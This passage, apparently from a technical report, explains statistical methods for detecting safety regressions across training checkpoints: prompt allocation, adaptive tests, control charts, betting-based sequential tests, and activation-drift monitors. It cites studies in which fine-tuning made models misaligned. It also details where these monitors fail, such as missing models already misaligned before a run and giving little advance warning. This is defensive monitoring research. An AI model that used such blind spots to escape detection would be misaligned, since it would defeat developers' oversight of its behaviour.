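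The judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If a judge catches every real failure but wrongly fails 1% of acceptable answers, a rise from 1% to 2% looks like a rise from 2% to 3%, and detecting it takes about 3,900 prompts instead of 2,300. With 3,900 prompts, the judge flags only about a hundred answers at each checkpoint, few enough for people to check them all.

Averaging a rare, severe failure with more frequent, milder ones does not help detect a change in the severe one. Suppose a severe failure doubles from 1% to 2% while sycophancy stays at 20%. With 500 prompts for each metric, the severe failure rate rises by 1.3 standard errors, but the average of the two rates rises by only 0.4. The average would need about 27,000 prompts per metric to detect the change with 80% power. If sycophancy also rose to 23%, the change in the average would be easier to detect, but mainly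 because of the sycophancy. Mild failures could be used as a warning of severe ones only if the two rise together during training, which a developer would have to check.

Collecting many answers to the same prompt can be worthwhile when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each model answered each request once, with no randomness, four of the five answered at most 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, the same four models had each answered between 18% and 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

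Few developers could collect 10,000 answers per prompt at every checkpoint. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolated from the prompts most likely to produce a failure. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

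### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer can run 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, divided among the four metrics that rose in the example. To minimise the standard error of a weighted average, the developer should make each metric's number of prompts proportional to w_k√v_k, where w_k is the metric's weight and v_k is the variance of its change per prompt (0.0948 for harmful compliance). If the composite is a sum of z-values, the best numbers are instead proportional to δ_k²/v_k, where δ_k is the metric's expected shift.

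| Metric | Equal split | Best for the average rate | Best for the sum of z-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 500 | 360 | 590 |
| Deception | 500 | 420 | 430 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | 680 | 370 |
| Reward hacking | 500 | 530 | 620 |

(The last two columns are rounded to the nearest ten.) Sycophancy gets the most prompts when the composite is the average rate, because it contributes the most noise and measuring it better helps most. It gets the fewest when the composite is a sum of z-values. Every metric then has the same noise, so extra prompts are most useful where the expected shift is large compared with the variance.

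But neither gains much over an equal split. The standard error of the average falls from 0.98 to 0.95 points, and the expected sum of z-values, divided by 2 as before, rises from 2.67 to 2.68. An equal split is therefore a good default when prompts cost about the same. When costs differ, the best number of prompts for estimating the average rate is proportional to w_k√(v_k/c_k), where c_k is the cost per prompt. If a reward hacking task costs 25 times as much as a chat question, the reward hacking metric should get a fifth as many prompts, relative to the other metrics, as it would if costs were equal.

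Prompts for rare, severe failures need to be allocated separately. Suppose the developer has 5,000 prompts and adds a fifth metric, for a severe failure with a 1% rate. Minimising the error of the five-metric average would allocate only about 460 prompts to the severe failure, because a rate near 1% contributes little noise. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take 2,300 prompts. If the developer set those aside first and split the other 2,700 equally among the original four metrics, the four-metric average would have about 84% power to detect its rise of 2.5 points.

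### Short and adaptive tests

The item response model can also identify the most useful prompts. The information that prompt *j* provides about a model is a_j² P(1 − P), where a_j is again the prompt's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing. The information is highest when *P* is 0.5. At that point, a prompt with a discrimination of 3 provides as much information as nine prompts with a discrimination of 1.

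A fixed short test contains prompts that are informative for many models. In an adaptive test, a program chooses prompts one at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative remaining prompt, which tends to be harder after a pass and easier after a failure.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of their three factors. On models not used to choose the prompts, rankings from the short tests correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 prompts reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so only the truthfulness test gained much from careful selection.

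About ten adaptive prompts were enough to recover the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. But with 50 prompts, random selection estimated the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. For the composite of all eight, with over-refusal scores reversed, about 55 random prompts matched 25 adaptive ones, and beyond 100 prompts the two methods were almost equal.

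In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive testing saves far more prompts on some benchmarks than on others. They counted the adaptive prompts needed to rank ten held-out models with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation with as many random prompts |
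|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, random prompts did slightly better than adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts were enough to reach 0.90, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

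Both studies tested how well a few prompts reproduce the scores or rankings of different models, which is much easier than detecting a small shift within one training run. Models from different companies can be tens of points apart, so a test can rank them correctly even if each score is several points off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 25-prompt truthfulness test typically misestimated a model's TruthfulQA score by about five points. Some of this error would be the same at two checkpoints and would cancel when their scores are compared, but nobody knows how much.

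Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether 40 prompts could detect a change in a single model. When they instructed models to be as cautious as possible throughout a test, ability typically rose by 1.69 units, and the check flagged 84% of these runs. When the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, ability moved by just 0.24 to 0.35 units. To catch those cases, they used a different check for unusual patterns of passes and failures.

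The closest evidence on checkpoints comes from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested 61 to 94 pretraining checkpoints from each of six models, mostly on capability benchmarks. For each training curve, they divided the sum of all rises and falls between successive checkpoints by the net change from first to last. A steadily rising curve would score about 1. With 100 prompts, the average was 6.1 for their adaptive test, 19.8 for random prompts and 30.5 for a fixed short test called tinyBenchmarks. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had already found that fixed tests of this kind estimate a model's average score well but make comparisons during training noisier.

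These results favour adaptive tests over fixed ones, but models change enormously during pretraining, and a two-point rise in harmful compliance is a much smaller change. An adaptive test may also give two checkpoints different prompts, which reduces the benefit of pairing. The method also relies on prompts that separated earlier models. If training weakens refusals in only one area, such as financial fraud, and the short test has no prompts about fraud, it will miss the change. Before relying on a short test, a developer could run it on checkpoints from earlier training runs to see whether it detects the same shifts as the full set of prompts.

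## How is a real shift told apart from ordinary variation during a training run?

Checkpoint noise arises because each training step adjusts the weights to fit a small batch of examples, and later batches may undo part of the adjustment. Unlike sampling error, it is a real but temporary difference between models. To tell a shift from checkpoint noise, the developer has to know how large the noise usually is.

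### How much scores vary between checkpoints

The most thorough measurements cover capability, not safety. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, also divided by their average. At 32 billion parameters, the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA had a signal of 6.4% and noise of 0.2%. SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, had a signal of 2.6% and noise of 1.3%, so two checkpoints from one run could differ on it by nearly as much as two different models.

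Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. If the scores are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between model size and the stability of task performance. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late in training. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of scores was between 0.5 and 2.9 points in eight task categories, but 0.6 points for the overall score. Much of the noise in the categories must have cancelled out in the overall score, which is encouraging for composite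 metrics.

Heineman and colleagues found that on some benchmarks, adding questions beyond the first thousand or two did little more to reduce checkpoint noise. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy had less of this noise than a machine-generated benchmark with about 30,000. This suggests that the noise doesn't come only from individual questions flipping at random, because a longer test would average that out.

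Comparable measurements of safety metrics are scarce, and the five rates of unsafe answers from an earlier section give only a rough idea of how much these metrics normally vary. Most of the other evidence comes from repeating a whole training run with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. On the capability benchmarks, at least, the scores that varied most between seeds also varied most between checkpoints.

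Safety results can depend heavily on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with two seeds each, and three became significantly misaligned with only one of the two seeds. For one large Qwen model, the last checkpoint to pass their safety test was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a very small Turkish model, reports 46, 30 and 59 failures on a test of the model's identity for three seeds of the same recipe. The released model, trained with an earlier recipe, had 38 failures, so the seed alone could decide which recipe looked better.

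A composite can also be less stable than its components. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same configuration had composite safety scores of 72.0 and 81.0. The formula compounded two unstable measurements, one of them a refusal rate based on only ten prompts.

A developer therefore needs to measure the noise in their own composite over a stretch of training where they have no reason to expect a shift. In tests by Heineman and colleagues, estimates from five checkpoints were usually less than twice the true standard deviation, but getting within 20% of it took about 20 checkpoints on most benchmarks. Without such an estimate, a change is hard to interpret. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit of commercial models, could not determine whether a change in Claude over five weeks was real because it included too few repeat measurements.

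Another approach is to measure how far harmless training moves the metrics. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, including harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and music theory. They counted a rise in deception, sycophancy or another failure only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's drift under harmless fine-tuning. The second condition matters because, with enough prompts, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

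### The limit on precision

Let τ be the standard deviation of a metric's checkpoint noise. If the noise at two checkpoints is independent, the variance of the measured difference between them is

Var = 2τ² + SE²

Here SE is the standard error of the difference due to sampling. It shrinks as the developer adds prompts, but 2τ² does not. If τ is 1 point, the difference has a standard deviation of at least √2, or about 1.4 points.

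A two-point rise is then ambiguous, because checkpoint noise alone would produce a rise at least that large about 8% of the time. If the true lasting rise is two points, a test for increases at the 5% level will detect it only 41% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. The rise would have to be about 3.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

In the running example, the average of the four rates that rose went from 10.0% to 12.5%, with a standard error of 0.98 points from sampling. That rise is 2.6 standard errors, well above the threshold of 1.645. Now suppose each of the four metrics also has checkpoint noise of 1 point. If the noise is independent between metrics, averaging reduces it to 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference grows to 1.2 points, and the rise is 2.1 standard errors, still above the threshold. But if all four metrics rise and fall together,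 the average keeps the full 1 point of noise, and the rise is only 1.5 standard errors, below the threshold.

### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise. The next table again assumes checkpoint noise of 1 point and unlimited prompts, and uses the average of ten earlier checkpoints as the baseline.

| Recent checkpoints averaged | Standard deviation of the difference | Smallest rise that passes | Power for a two-point rise |
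|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.8 | over 99% |

Averaging the baseline alone raises the power from 41% to 60% without delaying detection, because those checkpoints already exist. Averaging recent checkpoints does delay it. If the failure rate suddenly jumped by five points, a single reading would almost certainly reveal it, but an average of eight would rise by only 0.6 points at first, below its threshold. The power in the table applies only once every checkpoint in the recent average comes from after the shift.

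A fixed number of prompts is better spread across several checkpoints than run on one. Running 500 prompts on each of four checkpoints gives about the same sampling error as running 2,000 on one, but only a quarter of the variance from checkpoint noise. The gain is smaller if the noise is correlated between neighbouring checkpoints. If that correlation is 0.5 and halves with each further step, averaging four checkpoints reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 point to 0.72, compared with 0.5 if the noise were independent.

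Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging scores across checkpoints helps in choosing training data. They checked how often small models trained on two different datasets ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, using the mean score of the last five checkpoints instead of the final one raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3%. Agreement on most individual benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point. Partway through training, a moving average predicted the models' final order better than a single checkpoint did at almost every step.

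Nishida and colleagues merged neighbouring checkpoints into a single model by averaging their weights, instead of averaging their scores. This reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 points to between 0.4 and 0.5. Merging also saves testing time, but the merged model never existed during training, and nobody has shown that it preserves the checkpoints' rare safety failures.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs at six checkpoints and used the rule of thumb that a gain is stable if its mean exceeds its standard deviation. If the six differences were independent, a gain would meet this rule by chance about 3% of the time. Differences at neighbouring checkpoints are rarely independent, so the true rate is probably higher.

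### Forty checks in one run

If the developer runs independent tests on 40 checkpoints, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On average there will be two.

Comparing every checkpoint with the same single baseline makes the tests dependent. If all the checkpoints have equal noise, the errors of any two comparisons correlate at 0.5, and the probability of at least one false alarm falls to about 44%. The expected number of false alarms is still two, so they come in clusters. If the baseline looked unusually safe by chance, much of the run can appear to have deteriorated.

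A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises the threshold from 1.645 to about 3.02 standard errors. This controls false alarms but tests each checkpoint separately, so six slightly high readings in a row would not trigger an alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a change. Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can also miss gradual change. If the failure rate rose by 0.2 points per checkpoint, it would be four points higher after 20 checkpoints, but no single increase would be large enough to notice.

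### Control charts

Factories use control charts to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and the same charts work on a composite score. The developer first converts each score to *z*, the number of standard deviations it lies above the baseline average. The standard deviation includes both checkpoint noise and sampling error.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over a small allowance *k*:

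C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

A CUSUM chart gives an alarm when its running sum, C_t, exceeds a limit *h*. A lasting rise in the metric makes the sum grow, while ordinary readings bring it back towards zero. The allowance, *k*, is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent readings more weight than old ones:

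E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

With λ = 0.2, the latest reading gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and so on. The average's long-run standard deviation is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or one third, so a limit of 1.0 is three times that standard deviation.

Suppose the four-metric average in the example has a baseline of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the later checkpoint is the last of eight.

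| Checkpoint | Average failure rate | CUSUM (limit 5) | EWMA (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 0.0 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 11.4% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 10.9% | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 12.1% | 3.0 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 11.2% | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 5.7 | 1.18 |

Both charts give an alarm at the eighth checkpoint, although no single reading is three standard deviations above the baseline. The CUSUM was last near zero at the third checkpoint, which suggests that the change began soon afterwards, so the developer can inspect the training data used from that point.

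The limit sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. These approximate figures assume independent, normally distributed noise and an exactly known baseline.

| Rule | False alarm within 40 checkpoints | Average checkpoints to detect a rise of 1 SD | Average checkpoints to detect a rise of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 1.645 | 87% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Single reading above 3 | 5% | 44 | 6.3 |
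| CUSUM, limit 3 | 28% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 10% | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 4% | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With a limit of 5, the CUSUM has about the same false alarm rate as the three-standard-deviation rule but detects the smaller rise four times as fast. It still takes about ten checkpoints, a quarter of the run, so a developer who saves only eight checkpoints will gain little from it for shifts this small.

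The false alarm rates are also optimistic, because nobody knows the baseline exactly. With an exact baseline and a limit of 5, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 930 checkpoints on average. A baseline estimated from ten checkpoints is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, and if it is too low by that amount, false alarms rise to about one every 95 checkpoints.

A chart of the average cannot show opposite changes that cancel out. The multivariate EWMA smooths each metric separately, then combines the smoothed values with the T-squared formula from an earlier section. Suppose the smoothed values are +0.9 for deception and −0.8 for sycophancy. Their average is only 0.05, but if their noise is independent, T-squared is (0.9² + 0.8²)/0.111, or about 13. With two metrics, the limit that gives one false alarm per 200 checkpoints is 9.65, so the chart signals a change.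 Multivariate CUSUMs work similarly. They keep a running total of deviations for each metric and shrink all the totals towards zero at every step.

Like T-squared, these charts also react to improvements, and they require the correlations between the metrics' noise. Five metrics have ten correlations and five variances, too many to estimate from ten quiet checkpoints. A reasonable compromise is to run a CUSUM on the composite and one on each metric, with higher limits to allow for the extra charts.

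### A test that allows continuous checking

Repeated testing is also a problem within a single comparison. Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts, finds nothing significant, adds another 100 and tests again. This invalidates an ordinary test, because its false alarm rate holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) explains this with the example of a drug trial.

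Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted a test that remains valid however often the developer looks. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the two models behave differently. If they behave alike, no strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a difference. The test repeats these steps:

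1. The baseline model and the new model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers *b* and *b′* on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each rating into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It aims to give higher numbers to ratings that are more typical of the baseline model.
3. The program calculates the betting score, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance for small changes.
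4. It multiplies the gambler's accumulated wealth by S.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the test stops and reports a shift. Otherwise the network learns from the new ratings and the test continues.

For a 5% false alarm rate, the wealth has to reach 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. This limit applies to the whole game, so the developer can check after every prompt without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

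The harmful-compliance prompts from the previous section show how the wealth grows. Of 1,000 prompts, the later checkpoint alone failed on 34 and the baseline alone failed on 14. Suppose φ is always +0.1 for a pass and −0.1 for a failure, and the tolerance is zero. Each of the 34 prompts multiplies the wealth by 1.2, each of the 14 multiplies it by 0.8, and the rest leave it unchanged. The final wealth is 1.2³⁴ × 0.8¹⁴, or 21.6, just enough to report a shift. If these 48 failures had been split evenly, the wealth would have fallen to 0.38.

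### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model and used Google's Perspective API to rate the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers. They ran the test 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. The test detected almost 80% of the checkpoints closest to the original model, and it needed fewer prompts for those that had changed more.

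False alarms were measured by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the answers. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Among the ten altered Llama checkpoints, one had a rate of 8% and the others had no false alarms. Each of these rates comes from only 24 runs, so 8% means two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The mathematical guarantee is much stronger evidence than these counts, or than the comparison with an ordinary test repeated after every batch. For two of the models, the ordinary test raised two false alarms in 24 runs, while the betting test raised one for one model and none for the other.

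The altered checkpoints had their safety training deliberately removed, so the detection rates are little help in judging a two-point rise in an ordinary run. In an experiment closer to normal development, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five mixtures of unrelated tasks, such as translation and mathematics. The test detected a change in toxicity in all five models when the tolerance was low. One of the five, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was the most toxic model tested, even more toxic than a version of Llama trained to refuse less.

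### Choosing the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, the test checks whether the two models' ratings differ at all. Two checkpoints from a training run almost always differ slightly, so with enough prompts the test will report checkpoint noise as a shift. The false alarm guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the checkpoints is real.

The tolerance can allow for ordinary variation. Richter and colleagues set it to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. During a training run, a developer could instead use the typical distance between neighbouring checkpoints from a period when the model is changing little.

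However, a tolerance reduces the test's power more than it seems to. In the harmful compliance example, a tolerance of 0.0038 would leave the gambler with 0.5 units instead of 21.6. A tolerance of 0.01 would make the wealth shrink however many prompts the developer adds, even though the distance between the two checkpoints can be almost 0.02 by the test's own measure. This is because the best constant bet increases the wealth by only about 0.43% per prompt, and the tolerance removes 1%. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects a shift assumes that the bets grow fast enough, and here no permitted bet does. A developer should use simulated shifts to check what the test can detect with a given tolerance.

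### Several behaviours and many checkpoints

To test several behaviours at once, Richter and colleagues propose giving the network separate ratings of each answer for behaviours such as toxicity, deception and sycophancy. The network then learns which combination of ratings separates the two models. The guarantee still holds because the network learns this combination from past prompts and bets only on new ones, whereas choosing weights after seeing the results would break it. However, all the behaviours must be able to occur on the same prompts and must share one tolerance. Separate tolerances require parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction.

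In the running example, each of the four metrics has its own prompts, so the developer could run a separate test for each and combine their wealth. Multiplying the wealth is valid if the tests are independent, and averaging it is valid even if they are dependent. The product is better for detecting a general decline. Four tests with a wealth of 2.5 each have a product of 39, which is enough for an alarm, although each is far below the threshold of 20. The average is better for detecting a large change in one behaviour. If one test has a wealth of 100 and the other three have 0.3 each, the average is 25 but the product is only 2.7. The developer has to choose between the two methods in advance.

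The guarantee applies to only one later model. Testing 40 checkpoints separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, brings back the 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the required wealth from 20 to 800 keeps the overall rate at 5%, but requires roughly 2.2 times as many prompts per checkpoint to detect the same shift. Carrying the wealth over from one checkpoint to the next also keeps the overall rate at 5%, but if the wealth has shrunk over a long stretch without a shift, the test will be slow to detect a late one.

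Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address this by starting a new gambler with one unit at every observation. Their method can track either the richest gambler, which is a form of CUSUM, or the total wealth of all of them, which follows the rule

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t)

where r_t is the return on the latest bet and λ_t is the fraction staked. If there is no shift, an alarm limit of 1/α gives an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. This is a weaker promise than a 5% chance over the whole run. With a limit of 20, false alarms could come every 20 observations, so a long run needs a much higher limit.

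Their version estimates normal behaviour from a calibration set, and 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. Monitors with a learned measure detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed one on three collections of real text and images, including notes from an AI system that documents medical appointments. They did not test training checkpoints, and their theory assumes independent observations, which successive checkpoints may not be.

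If none of these methods gives an alarm, that doesn't show that the model is unchanged. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a betting test that can show whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a chosen tolerance. The test keeps the probability of a wrong decision below a set level. People grade selected answers one at a time, guided by a judge model's predictions, until there is enough evidence to decide. On two sets of question-answering data, the method needed fewer human grades than the alternatives.

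A test for a shift in a safety metric works better when people grade some of the answers the judge is confident about, as well as those it is uncertain about. The usual approach rarely checks the confident ones. A confident mistake would then change the estimate so much that the test can place only small bets, which makes it slow even if no such mistake ever occurs.

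## What have experiments on real checkpoints found?

The most direct evidence from real training runs comes from Nghiem and colleagues, who compared one combined number with the seven readings used to compute it. These readings come from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, rather than from failure rates. Checking a checkpoint therefore takes only 115 prompts, with no written answers and no judge.

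### Seven readings from a model's activations

The activations at one layer of these models form a list of roughly 4,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Before fine-tuning, the researchers looked for directions in this space that correspond to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

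For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it. One harmlessness instruction tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite tells it to disregard safety and ethics. They combined every instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model would begin its answer. This gave 150 points on each side. The trait's direction *d* runs from the average of one side to the average of the other, scaled to a length of 1:

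d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

At each later checkpoint, they ran 115 prompts that don't mention the traits, such as a question about favourite music, and averaged the activations. The drift on trait *k* is the distance that this average has moved along the trait's direction since the start:

drift_k(t) = (h_t − h_0) · d_k

A negative drift on harmlessness means that, on ordinary prompts, the activations have moved toward those produced by the instructions to disregard safety.

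To find out which drifts go with bad behaviour, the researchers then fine-tuned each of their four models three times on each of four datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mixture with some harmful requests that the assistant fulfils). They also asked 72 open-ended questions at each of the 624 checkpoints and had GPT-4o grade the answers. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate is above 6%.

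The labels are rough because a checkpoint counts as dangerous once about five of its 72 answers are misaligned. A measured rate near 6% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so some checkpoints near the threshold probably have the wrong label. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same dangerous-or-safe verdict on the last checkpoint of all 36 test runs, but it graded the same answers, so this agreement doesn't reduce the sampling error.

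### One combined axis against seven readings

The test runs used three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

The researchers used the first principal component of the drifts as the combined number, so the weights reflect how much the readings vary. This component accounts for 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52) have the largest weights, while honesty has 0.30 and power-seeking has −0.31. A developer setting the weights of a safety composite by hand might well choose similar ones.

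| Input | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven readings | random forest | 4 of 217 (1.8%) | 5 of 251 |
| Seven readings | weighted sum | 36 of 217 (16.6%) | 53 of 251 |
| Combined axis | random forest | 41 of 217 (18.9%) | 12 of 251 |

In the middle row, a weighted sum of the seven readings missed almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the combined axis and raised far more false alarms, even with weights learned from labelled checkpoints. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the random forest combined the readings, rather than from keeping all seven. A weighted sum lets an improvement in one reading offset a decline in another, whereas a decision tree can treat a large fall in one reading as dangerous regardless of the others.

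Quite different sets of drifts can add up to the same position on the axis. The two Llama runs from the first section both ended at about 0.49, but the run on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the run on wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. Harmlessness has about twice the weight of honesty, so a one-unit fall in harmlessness moves a model about as far along the axis as a two-unit fall in honesty.

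The size of the gap is uncertain. Of the 41 dangerous checkpoints that the axis missed, 35 came from Llama and none from Qwen, so a different selection of models could have given a very different figure. The 468 checkpoints also come from only 36 runs. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence intervals are 7.8% to 32.1% for the axis and 0.4% to 3.6% for the seven readings.

A random forest using only the honesty direction did much better than the axis, missing 2.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29% (63 checkpoints), including every dangerous Llama checkpoint, even though harmlessness and helpfulness have the largest weights on the axis. The researchers chose both sets of directions without looking at the test data. They also found that the most useful traits differed from model to model, so a developer can't simply adopt the honesty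 direction. The seven directions overlap, so the trait names are only a rough guide to what each one measures.

The choice of traits still mattered. When the researchers replaced them with seven traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and it missed 43.9% when they used random directions.

Drift alone is a poor sign of danger. In another experiment, the researchers trained each model on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, using reckless answers in some runs and cautious answers to the same prompts in others. The cautious training moved Llama's readings 72% as far as the reckless training did, but the cautiously trained Llama gave no misaligned answers. The monitor still separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones fairly well, missing 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. However,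 Qwen had only 8 dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor missed 4 of them.

### Where the monitor fails

The monitor seldom gives advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered their first alarm before the measured rate of misaligned answers crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. On average, the alarm came 0.4 training steps before the crossing, with checkpoints ten steps apart. A developer could use the monitor to decide which checkpoints deserve a full behavioural test, but could not rely on it to give enough warning to stop a run before the behaviour changes.

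The alarm threshold also depends on the training method. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On models with all weights trained, the same monitors missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. They still ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one 93% of the time, but their predictions were too low. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding that threshold required labels from the new runs.

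Rewording the instructions that define the traits had a similar effect, raising the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. A random forest trained on the four original models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After retraining on that model's data, it missed 16.4%. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, it missed none without retraining.

For longer runs, the combined axis worked better than the seven separate readings. The researchers trained models for 626 steps, about five times as long as before, and gave a simple classifier each checkpoint's position on the axis and its step count. It caught every dangerous checkpoint and raised no false alarms on three of the four models. On the fourth, Gemma, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe checkpoints. When given all seven readings and the step count instead, the same classifier wrongly flagged 95% of Llama's safe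 checkpoints. Seven readings give a classifier more ways to learn patterns that hold only for short runs.

The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned before the run began, probably because its readings measure movement away from the run's starting point, and these models had already moved before it started. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. With any danger threshold up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones.

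A developer also needs labelled examples of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports runs from the calibration data, three dangerous examples remained for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint from those three models. A random forest can't predict a rate higher than the highest in its training data, so a monitor calibrated only on safe runs would not flag any dangerous checkpoints.

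It isn't clear how much of this applies to the largest models. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Nghiem and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters and did not test reinforcement learning.

### A score computed from the weights

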